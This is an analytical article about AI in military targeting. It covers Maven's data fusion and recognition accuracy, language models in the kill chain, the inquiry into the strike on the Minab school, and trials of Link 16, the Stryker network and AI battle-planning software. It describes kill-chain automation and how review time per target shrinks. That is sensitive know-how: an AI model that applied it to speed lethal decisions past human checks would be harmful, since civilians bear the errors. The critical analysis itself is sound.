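Suppose a satellite photographs a missile launcher parked under trees. The image is one of many inputs to Maven. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected the system to 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by Matt Mande and Gregory Allen. These sources include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents, many in incompatible formats. Maven converts the data and puts it on one map.

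A computer-vision model finds a launcher and draws a yellow box around it. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and places that are off limits to attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. An analyst then reviews the label. Before a confirmed launcher becomes a target, staff must establish its location, decide whether they may lawfully attack it and rank it against other targets, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven.

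Another program then compares the aircraft, guns and missiles that could hit the launcher by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike, and proposes a ranking. A commander chooses one and approves the attack, and Maven can send the order straight to the Army's artillery control system, so nobody has to retype the coordinates. Palantir representatives told the defence publisher Janes in May 2026 that a force could automate these steps so far that a person only approves the target. In trials, a soldier approved the target on a phone or tablet. After the strike, users watch the site through drones and record the damage. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven can process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

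| Step | Main software | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Combine the feeds | Ordinary data processing | Decide which feeds to connect |
| Find and label objects | Computer vision | Review the labels |
| Build the target list | Ordinary database; language models can draft and rank lists | Decide what is lawful and what matters most |
| Match a weapon to the target | Recommendation algorithm | Choose an option |
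| Approve and send the order | Ordinary workflow software | Approve or refuse |
| Assess the strike | Ordinary database; language models can read the reports | Judge the damage and whether to strike again |

The whole sequence can be short. Manson said in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that in 2022 American staff found what they believed was a Russian mobile missile launcher and told the Ukrainians, who hit it 18 minutes later.

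### What the language models add

In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Claude, Anthropic's language model, to classified networks. Maven's users could then ask questions in plain English instead of searching the map layer by layer. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can also find patterns in thousands of computer-vision detections, help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. For clerical work, the models search uploaded documents, help staff work out what they may share with allies, and help draft one-page reports for superiors, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish summary of BBC reporting.

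Computer vision mostly helps with perception, but Batir's examples involve understanding and anticipating, where mistakes are harder to catch. An analyst can check a yellow box by looking at the picture inside it, but would have to read 300 reports to find out whether a summary of them had left out the important one.

An official at the agency told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, in addition to a tenfold gain from computer vision. Mande and Allen repeat these figures but give no corresponding figures for errors.

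The military has since had to replace Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and set a six-month deadline for dropping its products. At the time, Claude was the only language model on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

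Accounts differ on when Maven stopped using Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said in September that Maven had switched to other models months earlier. But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in Maven (MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). On 5 October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Claude. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*, a California judge had sided with Anthropic in August over broader federal restrictions, but an appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation on 25 September.

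OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok seem to have taken over at least some of the work. Michael said that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He did not say which made the fewest mistakes. Different models tend to fail in different ways, so an analyst who has learned when to double-check Claude will have to learn this again for its replacements.

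### How well Maven recognises objects

The most detailed public figures on Maven's accuracy are old. In 2024 Bloomberg reported Pentagon figures showing that Maven recognised objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in poor conditions. Probasco found that soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises also noticed its algorithms getting worse when the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve them. In an earlier case, Microsoft found it so hard to tell types of object apart, sometimes from as few as three pixels, that it used only two labels, "people" and "vehicles", which do not distinguish a fighter from a child.

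Maven's models have probably improved since 2024, but no newer recognition rate seems to be public. Stanley told Congress in May 2026 that advanced AI can search large amounts of data faster, and often more accurately, than any analyst alone, but he gave no figures for accuracy. In April 2026, the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven was performing in Iran (Pigman, 2026, *AI at war*).

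Even a model that is worse than a person at judging each image can find far more, because people cannot look at everything. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar said that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images. Suppose that a day's images show 1,000 launchers, that analysts have time to view 5% of the images, and that the 2024 rates are the chances of spotting a launcher. Analysts working alone would find:

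1,000 × 5% × 84% = 42

If the model scans every image and analysts check what it flags, they would find:

1,000 × 60% × 84% = 504

That is twelve times as many. The model would still miss 400 launchers, and an analyst who looks only at yellow boxes will not find them. False alarms could matter more, because launchers, like the fighters Lavender is used to find, are rare. The 60% figure does not measure how often Maven raises false alarms.

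### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known evidence of Maven's efficiency comes from Probasco. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, a targeting cell of about 20 people performed as well as the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which drew on more than 2,000 people and is widely considered the most efficient in American history. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. CSIS dates the result to exercises in 2023 and 2024, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date it to 2022.

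Needing so many fewer people is a large gain, even if the figures are rough. But Probasco was studying how the Army built the software, and her comparison includes no error rates for either cell. It also compares a cell fighting a war in 2003 with a corps that was practising. The figure of 20 covers only the cell, not the engineers from at least 21 companies who helped develop the system. Satellites and communications had also improved since 2003, so not all of the difference is due to Maven.

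Palantir's staff have since made broader claims. One of its architects said in March 2026 that targeting would normally take 2,000 intelligence officers and "Now that's 20", according to *Integrated AI*, as if the exercise result were everyday practice. Shyam Sankar, the company's chief technology officer, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in Iran in two weeks. If that person worked twelve hours a day, each target got about five minutes:

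14 × 12 × 60 / 2,000 ≈ 5

This is planning time. Other people may have spent much longer gathering the intelligence or reviewing the plans.

### A thousand targets in 24 hours

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, which Mande and Allen call ten times what was possible before Maven. Manson cautioned that the total was "not exclusively down to AI". It also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were in range and how much planning the military had done.

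The average of 86 seconds per target (24 hours divided by 1,000) does not measure how long anyone spent checking one, because many people work at the same time and the military had prepared many of the targets long before, in some cases over years. Most aircraft follow the 72-hour air tasking cycle, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that only a few wait on call for targets that appear later. Most of the targets that aircraft hit on the first day were therefore almost certainly on a list before the war began.

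An average could also hide hasty decisions. If staff had spent ten hours on each of 900 prepared targets and ten minutes on each of 100 new ones, the average would still be about nine hours. Long preparation also does not help if the information is out of date, as it apparently was for a school in Minab that American forces hit on the first day.

New targets probably made up more of the list as the military used up the prepared ones. Pigman, citing CSIS, reports that American forces were still striking 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. According to the White House, the 13,000 targets of the first 38 days included more than 2,000 command-and-control sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. There seem to be no public figures for how many of these the military identified after the war began, or for how long staff spent on those.

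### Whether faster decisions were as careful

Mande and Allen write that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". They infer this from users' ability to assign tasks and check the software's labels on the same screen. That makes careful checking possible, but it does not show that people check carefully when there are 400 targets a day. Israeli officers could also check the names that Lavender flagged, and one said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each.

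Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, offers a better reason to think speed and rigour are compatible. He said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97% of their time getting data together and only 3% analysing it. On those figures, a ten-hour job included 18 minutes of analysis. If software did all the gathering instantly, the time for each target would depend on how many an analyst had to handle:

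| Targets per analyst in ten hours | Analysis time for each |
|---|---|
| 1, with data gathered by hand | 18 minutes |
| 10, with gathering automated | 60 minutes |
| 33, with gathering automated | 18 minutes |
| 100, with gathering automated | 6 minutes |

An analyst could thus handle ten times as many targets as before and still think about each for more than three times as long. But faster gathering alone cannot increase output more than about 33 times without reducing the time spent analysing each target. Going from 2,000 people to 20 is a hundredfold change. If Cukor's rough percentages hold for the whole cell and the two cells were doing the same work, software must also have taken over some of the analysis, such as counting vehicles, or people must have done less of it.

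Probasco reports that Army leaders want to go faster still and hope to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to reject targets. Maven can already generate 1,000 recommendations an hour, according to Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. If 20 people divided that many decisions equally, they would have 72 seconds for each one. If three of them, an analyst, a lawyer and a commander, had to look at each decision, they would have 24 seconds apiece.

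To test Mande and Allen's claim, the military could have trained staff assess the same mix of real targets, decoys and civilian buildings with and without Maven, then compare wrong approvals, missed targets and time taken. No such results seem to be public. Users would also need to know when Maven is likely to be wrong. The Army is developing a standard eight-hour course for operators and wants to deliver it soon because units are getting the system so quickly, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*.

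There is even less evidence about Maven's effect on the course of the war. Stanley told Congress that the question was no longer whether this way of fighting works but how to extend it to more than three million users. As evidence he cited the number of targets struck and gains in speed, such as coordinating targeting in the Middle East in hours instead of weeks. Klare reports that American officials also believe fast retargeting kept Iran from rebuilding its forces. That would be a military benefit, but a count of targets cannot confirm it, because it does not show which weapons Iran could still use or what its leaders decided. The BBC's sources described American operations against Iran as still under way in late September, more than five months after the 38 days ended. That month Stanley said that the Pentagon had underestimated how long wars would last and was now working out how to supply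 fights of 90 to 180 days.

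## The strike on a school in Minab: what went wrong and what part software played

On the first day of the war with Iran, American forces hit about a thousand targets, including a primary school. The Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, a southern city of 80,000 people, stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and American records still listed its building as part of the base. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. By late November 2026, a Pentagon inquiry had been almost complete for months, but the department had not published it. The public account therefore depends on unnamed officials, satellite images and outside investigators.

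### The strike and the dead

Saturday 28 February was the first day of the Iranian school week. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that teachers heard that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. and called parents to pick up their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools were closing. The provincial governor said the school was hit at 10:45, according to Amnesty International (2026), and some pupils were still waiting for their parents.

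*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school building and its grounds. The Associated Press could not verify the number of missiles. Just Security notes that the United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks.

Counts of the dead differ, partly because some news reports give the Iranian state media figure of 168 as the total, while others give it as the number of children and add 14 teachers. SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports both the larger version and Amnesty's lower count. The best-documented figure comes from Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, which spent months checking open sources and identified 157 of the dead.

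| Source | Deaths | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, larger version | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian officials, March | At least 175 | Most |
| Iranian state media, smaller version | 168 | Most |
| Airwars | 157 identified, possibly up to 168 | 123 identified |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |

The school taught both boys and girls, and ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) counts 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead. In March, an Iranian-American journalist had questioned the Iranian toll in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, asking why 65 boys would have been in a girls' school.

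### How the school stayed on the target list

Satellite images from 2013 show the building inside the naval base. By 2016 a fence separated it from the base, and the school had its own entrance. The New York Times (2026) found that watchtowers near the building had gone, and that someone had painted a sports field on the asphalt and coloured the walls blue and pink. An image from December 2025 shows dozens of people playing in the yard, according to LiFO's *CNN για πλήγμα στο σχολείο στο Ιράν*. Military Times reports that the school had a website and was active on social media.

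An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. But the tool was not linked to the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the official database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes MIDB as a system from the 1980s that still relies heavily on manual entry. Its planned replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times, and nobody corrected the record.

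The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs both databases, had prioritized China, North Korea and Iran's missiles over Iran's navy, so a record for a naval base in Minab could become outdated.

Accounts differ on how old the information was. CNN reported that much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old, so it would date from before or around the time the fence went up. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites reporting that targeting staff used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. Yet a commercial image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. If the military's images dated from about 2019, the signs of a school should have been visible to anyone looking, so their age alone would not explain the mistake.

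In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first attack, meant to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was a high-priority target. According to The New Indian Express, negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack, which left staff only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets. Analysts first updated the records of missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats. They left many fixed sites for later and had not reached all of them when the war began.

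Staff entered the Minab site into Maven under its old label as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that confidence in the label stayed high throughout later reviews.

### What the inquiries have found so far

By 11 March a preliminary military inquiry had concluded that the United States was responsible for the strike. Officers at Central Command had created the target's coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, the Times reported. Investigators had considered whether AI models or other data-processing software caused the mistake, but officials thought this unlikely and described the mistake as a common human error.

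It was still unclear why the building was a target. One person told The Washington Post (2026) that there was at first "some confusion" about its presence on the target list. Another said that an arms depot in the area was also a target, but did not know whether officials had mistaken the school for it.

The March accounts had left open whether anyone knew the target information was old. In July CNN reported that two of the military's own databases, MIDB and MARS, contained warnings that information about some Iranian targets was badly out of date and needed checking. The warnings also appeared in the system for developing targets, where a senior officer had to approve adding a site to the strike list. Senior commanders approved some of these sites anyway, which two of CNN's sources attributed to "expediency". *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan,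 2026) adds that the analyst's 2019 observation never reached decision-makers.

On 17 September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in a non-binding report that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. NHPR's *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the mission considered the school building "the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base. The mission found no evidence of military use. It thought the failure went beyond negligence because American forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly.

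The mission also wrote that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. This is hard to reconcile with American officials' accounts, which attribute the strike to an old label on a building. Both accounts could be true if someone linked a report about a commander to a site already listed as military, but no published evidence shows this happened.

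Bloomberg's report four days later gave the fullest account of the Pentagon's inquiry. Officials involved in the inquiry described an accumulation of smaller decisions and missed opportunities: old intelligence, hurried planning, too few civilian-protection staff and too much reliance on AI. They said some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why they expected this.

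### What the Pentagon has not published

Central Command appointed a general from outside the command to investigate, and he submitted a first version of his report in April, according to lawmakers cited in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. In October Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the report would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November (Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026)). ABC Color reported on 27 November that the Pentagon still had not released its findings. By comparison, the military admitted its mistake within three weeks of the Kabul strike in 2021.

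Donald Trump blamed Iran in March and said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told Congress in May that the inquiry had linked the damage to an American strike, but the US government has not formally accepted responsibility. Families of the victims have begun a civil case in Tehran against the United States.

After an attack, the military normally assesses the damage in up to three stages. In the last, analysts review all the relevant images and intelligence. Cohen reports that nobody had ordered that stage for Minab by early July. His sources said that not ordering it was unprecedented for a noteworthy strike and that it could have run alongside the general's inquiry. A US official disagreed, saying that the inquiry was meant to replace that stage and had needed more time because the failures went back years.

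Senator Kaine, a Democrat, asked Hegseth why the school had remained on the target list after the analyst's warning, and what procedures exist for reviewing a target once someone raises a concern (Kaine, 2026). The public also doesn't know who approved the site, whether that officer saw a warning about it, or what Maven displayed. It is unclear whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable to skip this check for the first day of a new campaign.

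### Warnings that commanders set aside

If CNN's account is right, the databases supplied relevant information that commanders did not use. Another sensor or a clearer map would not necessarily have changed that decision.

The warnings, however, showed only that a record was old. The analyst had noted that this particular place had changed, but the people approving targets seem to have received only the warnings. If hundreds of records carried the same warning, a commander could know that some sites might have become civilian without knowing which ones.

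Even so, commanders could have postponed strikes on these sites until someone checked them. A simple calculation shows what that choice depended on. Let q be the chance that a site with an old record has become civilian, and let destroying a genuine military target be worth 1. Let L be the harm of hitting a civilian site, on the same scale, and d the share of a military target's value that the attacker loses by waiting. If the check always gives the right answer, the expected payoffs are:

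strike now = (1 − q) − qL

check first = (1 − q)(1 − d)

Checking first is therefore better when:

d < qL / (1 − q)

Suppose that 2% of the sites with old records have become civilian. This figure is invented, and so are the values for harm below.

| Harm of hitting a civilian site (L) | When checking first is better |
|---|---|
| 4 | If waiting costs less than about 8% of the target's value |
| 20 | If waiting costs less than about 41% |
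| 50 | Even if waiting means losing the target altogether |

A 98% chance of being right isn't enough when the remaining 2% includes a full school. Waiting is also usually less risky with a building than with the car in Kabul, which officers were afraid of losing. The commanders did have a reason to hurry, since they wanted to cripple the Guard's navy before it could respond. If they also believed that a senior officer was inside, as the UN account suggests, they had more to lose by waiting. But the need to hurry didn't make a ten-year-old record more reliable.

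CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts seem to conflict, because people who had seen a warning should not have been highly confident in the label. Both could be true if a senior officer waived the warning early on and later reviewers assumed that someone had dealt with it. The approval records would show whether those reviewers could still see the warning.

### Did staff rely too much on Maven?

Bloomberg's report is the main evidence that reviewers expected Maven to catch outdated information. If they did, they may have taken the absence of an alert as a sign that the record was sound, which would be automation bias. Maven also cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to several minutes, so staff had less chance of noticing a problem by accident.

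Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but added that users' expectations often come to differ from the contract. Palantir could therefore be right about its obligations even if officers relied on Maven for a check it did not perform.

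To confirm this explanation, investigators would need to ask the people who reviewed the Minab site what they thought Maven had checked, and compare their answers with Maven's logs. The logs might show whether anyone opened the original record or looked at a recent image. It would also help to know whether reviewers checked targets that came through Maven less than they checked other targets.

There is no public evidence that computer vision mistook the school for a naval building. The school's label came from a database, so Maven's poor scores for recognising objects in bad weather have little relevance here. The role of Claude, the language model then built into Maven, is less certain. The Times reported that it did not directly create targets but helped officers identify points of interest, while Military Times wrote that it ranked targets and drafted legal justifications. If Claude summarised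 the Minab record and left out a warning, its saved output should show the omission.

### Did people fail to maintain the records?

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former military officials who blamed people for the strike, pointing to old, human-compiled data that staff had fed into Maven. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

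The same kind of mistake has happened without modern AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were spread thin.

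The outdated record is the best-supported explanation, because it appears in nearly every account of the American inquiry. If someone had corrected it in 2019, the building would probably not have been on the target list. The record's editing history would show who revalidated it and what images they used. An audit of other fixed targets in Iran would show whether Minab was a rare lapse or one of many.

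But the blame can't be divided cleanly between people and AI. People decided which databases to connect, how Maven would display old records and how much checking to leave to it. An officer who trusts software to do a job it wasn't built to do has made a human error, but better software or training could make that error less likely.

### Did political pressure leave too little time?

Three sources told CNN that Pentagon leaders kept pressing junior officers for targets just before the war and for weeks after it began (Xinhua). Bloomberg's sources said that the demand for a huge first attack had left less time to finalise targets.

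Time-stamped orders and approvals could show how much pressure contributed. It was probably an important cause if commanders waived warnings much more often in the last days of February than in earlier planning, but it mattered less if they had routinely approved old records for years. The Minab record had passed several reviews before the rush, so pressure cannot explain the original error. It is a better explanation for why nobody caught the error at the end.

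The pressure also came from the choice of how many sites to strike on the first day. With the same number of analysts, commanders could have maintained the standard of checking by striking fewer.

### Did cuts to civilian-protection staff matter?

After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon built up teams to reduce civilian harm. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the teams worked with commanders on target planning, helped confirm that targets were military and drew up "no-strike" lists of places such as schools. About 200 people once worked on this, according to SAN. Hegseth cut the staff by around 90%, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. ProPublica's *Top commanders told Hegseth not to cut civilian protection program* reports that senior commanders had advised against the cuts.

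Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Officials told Bloomberg this was partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews were not compulsory but had become routine.

It is uncertain whether a full team would have found the school. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre from 2024, told the Associated Press that people there knew the no-strike list was already out of date. The centre stopped updating it after the cuts. A letter from Crow and Warren, two Democratic members of Congress, cites an inspector general's finding that hiring delays and a lack of guidance from senior leaders had slowed the programme.

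The Pentagon could test this explanation by giving former team members the Minab file as it stood in February, mixed with files on real bases and other civilian buildings, without telling them which was which. If most of them identified the school in the time they would have had, the cuts probably removed a check that would have worked. If most accepted the old label, the team would have needed better information as well as more people.

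### Repairs since the strike

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for facts that would disqualify it and inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. Some targeting experts have also suggested automatically comparing target records with public services such as Google Maps and sending any discrepancies to a person for review.

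These and other repairs would act on different parts of the process:

| What failed | Possible repair | State of the repair | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2019 note did not reach the targeting database | Connect the databases and finish replacing MIDB | Years behind schedule | Someone must still act on the note |
| Reviewers did not notice that the label was wrong | Maven's new recheck | Built | It may miss errors or raise too many false alarms |
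| Nobody used public evidence of the school | Automatic comparison with public maps | Proposed | Maps can be wrong, and an enemy can falsify them |
| No civilian-protection specialist reviewed the site | Restore the teams | Central Command has refilled a few posts, and the Pentagon is considering a partial restoration | Commanders may not involve them |
| Commanders approved sites despite warnings | Require a recent image before anyone can approve a site with an old record | No public sign of such a rule | Fewer targets would be ready on the first day |

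Comparing the records with public maps might have helped most with the warnings. Analysts could have started with a short list of the old records that conflicted with a map showing a school or a clinic, rather than a long list of all of them. An enemy might learn to label a barracks as a school, so a mismatch should lead analysts to look more closely at the target, not remove it automatically.

Maven's new function could do the same job if it is accurate, but the only public evidence that it works is one anonymous report. The Pentagon could plant known errors in a copy of the database and count how many the function finds and how many correct records it wrongly flags. The function would find the 2019 note only if it drew on the tool that holds the note. Central Command would also have to tell its staff exactly what the function checks, or they may again expect it to catch errors it was not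 designed to find.

Neither of these would stop a commander in a hurry from approving a target despite a warning. A rule requiring a recent image would, unless senior officers could waive it as easily as they seem to have waived the warnings in February. Such a rule could lead to deaths by delaying strikes on targets that can move or that threaten troops directly, so it would suit buildings better than missile launchers.

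Officers also need to learn what went wrong. Cohen's sources said Central Command had let only a handful of people see what its investigators learned from interviewing those involved in the strike. American forces were still attacking Iran, and commanders choosing new targets could have used that information to avoid the same mistake.

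## Trials with trained crews: Link 16, the Stryker brigade and machine-made plans

Armed forces can repeat an exercise many times with and without a new piece of equipment, whereas nobody can repeat the first day of the war with Iran using an accurate record of the Minab school. In the mid-1990s the US Air Force compared fighter pilots with and without Link 16, a radio network that shows them the aircraft other crews have detected. Pilots who had it did far better in mock air combat. A later test of the Army's first Stryker brigade also showed a large gain. In January 2026 the Air Force reported that software had written better battle plans than trained crews in an experiment the previous autumn. The Link 16 trial is the best evidence of the three because its two groups differed in little except the data link.

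### F-15s with and without the data link

Congress had asked for the trial, in which F-15 fighters flew more than 12,000 sorties as part of regular pilot training. Groups of two to eight "Blue" F-15s fought mock battles against "Red" groups that were at least as large. An AWACS radar aircraft directed the Blue side. Some Blue groups shared information only by voice radio, while others also had Link 16. The Red pilots had only voice radio.

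The research organisation RAND analysed the results in *Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005), by Daniel Gonzales and colleagues. They report how many Red aircraft the Blue side shot down for each aircraft it lost:

| | Voice only | Voice and Link 16 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.10 | 8.11 | 2.6 times |
| Night | 3.62 | 9.40 | 2.6 times |

At the daytime rates, an F-15 force that shot down 80 Red aircraft would lose about 26 of its own with voice alone and 10 with Link 16. The ratios do not show how much of the gain came from extra kills and how much from fewer losses.

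Voice radio is slow because only one person can speak on a channel at a time, and an AWACS controller can describe about three aircraft in ten seconds. A battle of four against four involves nine aircraft, counting the AWACS, so going through them once takes about 30 seconds. A jet flying at 300 metres a second covers nine kilometres in that time. Each pilot has to build a mental map from these reports and keep guessing how it has changed. Link 16 has 128 time slots a second, each long enough to describe one aircraft, and it shows all the aircraft on a screen in the cockpit. Some of the positions are still a few seconds old, because the AWACS radar takes ten seconds to complete a sweep.

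Pilots told RAND that because they spent less time working out where everyone was, they could fit in more attacks before running low on fuel, and turn towards an enemy earlier and from a better angle. They could also chase enemy aircraft towards colleagues who were waiting with their radars off. Wingmen, who normally flew defensive patrols while their leaders attacked, could attack too.

### What the trial measured and what RAND inferred

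The F-15 groups did the same job under the same conditions, unlike the two targeting cells in Maven's best-known comparison, so it is much easier to attribute the difference in their results to the equipment. To find out how the data link had produced its effect, RAND researchers scored each stage between the network and the kill ratio from 0 to 1 for a single model engagement of four against four. A report of an aircraft's position counted fully if it was less than a second old, a quarter if it was up to ten seconds old, and not at all after that.

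| Stage | Voice only | Link 16 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information the group shared | 0.15 | 1.00 | Model |
| Information each pilot had | 0.40 | 0.91 | Model |
| Each pilot's awareness | 0.45 | 0.91 | Model, with an assumption about how well pilots remember old reports |
| Quality of decisions | 0.20 | 1.00 | Whether pilots would know enough to use the tactics they had described |
| Effectiveness | 0.38 | 1.00 | Kill ratios from the trial, with the Link 16 result set to 1 |

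Only the last row comes from the flights. RAND had no data on what pilots knew or decided in the air, so it relied on formal interviews with two pilots and discussions with four others. The Pentagon office that sponsored the study also paid for Tisserand's favourable account of networks in the invasion of Iraq. The kill ratios predate that office and are strong evidence that the link improved results. The explanation in the upper rows is plausible but much less tested.

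The comparison would be weaker if the pilots with Link 16 were also more skilled or more eager to prove themselves. RAND describes the two groups' training and doctrine as similar, but says future work still needs to separate the network's effect from that of changes in tactics. These effects cannot be fully separated, because part of the benefit came from giving wingmen a different job. An air force that bought Link 16 but kept its wingmen on defensive patrol would gain less from it.

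### The first Stryker brigade

RAND's other 2005 study, *The Stryker Brigade Combat Team*, also led by Gonzales, covered a much larger unit. A Stryker brigade has several thousand soldiers and about 300 eight-wheeled armoured vehicles, many with digital maps showing friendly units and reported enemy positions. The first such brigade went through a certification exercise in Louisiana in 2003 that included an attack on a mock town defended by a resident opposing force. The researchers compared the brigade with a light infantry brigade that lacked the digital network.

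| Measure | Light infantry brigade | Stryker brigade |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the information available | about 10% | about 80% |
| Time to reach a key decision | about 24 hours | about 3 hours |
| Friendly casualties for each enemy casualty | about 10 | about 1 |

These gains are larger than those of the F-15s, but their cause is less clear. Light infantry mostly approach a town on foot or in unarmoured trucks, whereas the Stryker brigade's soldiers rode in vehicles that protected them from rifle fire. The brigade also had its own reconnaissance squadron, drones and additional intelligence staff, and it had trained intensively with its new equipment. Any of these differences could have reduced casualties without the digital maps. The reconnaissance squadron could also have improved the commander's information without a better network.

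To separate the causes, the Army would have had to repeat the attack with a Stryker brigade using only voice radio and with a light brigade equipped with the network. That would have been expensive, since each run occupies thousands of people for weeks. Chance, such as whether the defenders guess the direction of the attack, can also have a large effect on a single exercise, whereas it tends to average out over 12,000 sorties. The faster decision is easier to link to the network than the casualties are, but deciding in three hours instead of 24 is better only if the decision is nearly as good as the one a staff would have made in the longer time.

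### Software that proposes plans

Link 16 and the Stryker network mainly showed people where things were. The Air Force's DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments tested software that recommends what to do. They took place in Las Vegas with air battle managers and other operators who direct aircraft in combat. According to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, the first experiment, in April 2025, dealt with deciding which actions against a target, or in support of a friendly unit, are possible, permissible and desirable. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that, according to the Air Force, software made this work seven times faster without adding mistakes.

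The second experiment, that summer, was about choosing the best available weapon for each target. Six companies and a military team watched crews do this unaided, then took two weeks to build tools to help them. Henley (2025), a public affairs officer for the Air Force wing involved, gives the official results in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. The tools made recommendations in less than ten seconds, offered 30 times more options than people working alone and were about as accurate as they were.

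Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team behind the experiments, was more cautious. He told reporters that some of the machines' plans would not have worked. In one kind of error, which he described in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the machine picked a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. A battle manager would easily spot the error in a plan to send tanks on an air mission, but might well miss the wrong choice of sensor.

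Published figures for the gain in speed vary widely. The general said that crews took about 16 minutes to produce three plans and the software took about eight seconds to produce ten, which is 120 times faster for the set and 400 times faster per plan. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, put the gain at 16 times. The lower figure may include the time people spent using the software's answers, which would make it more useful to a commander.

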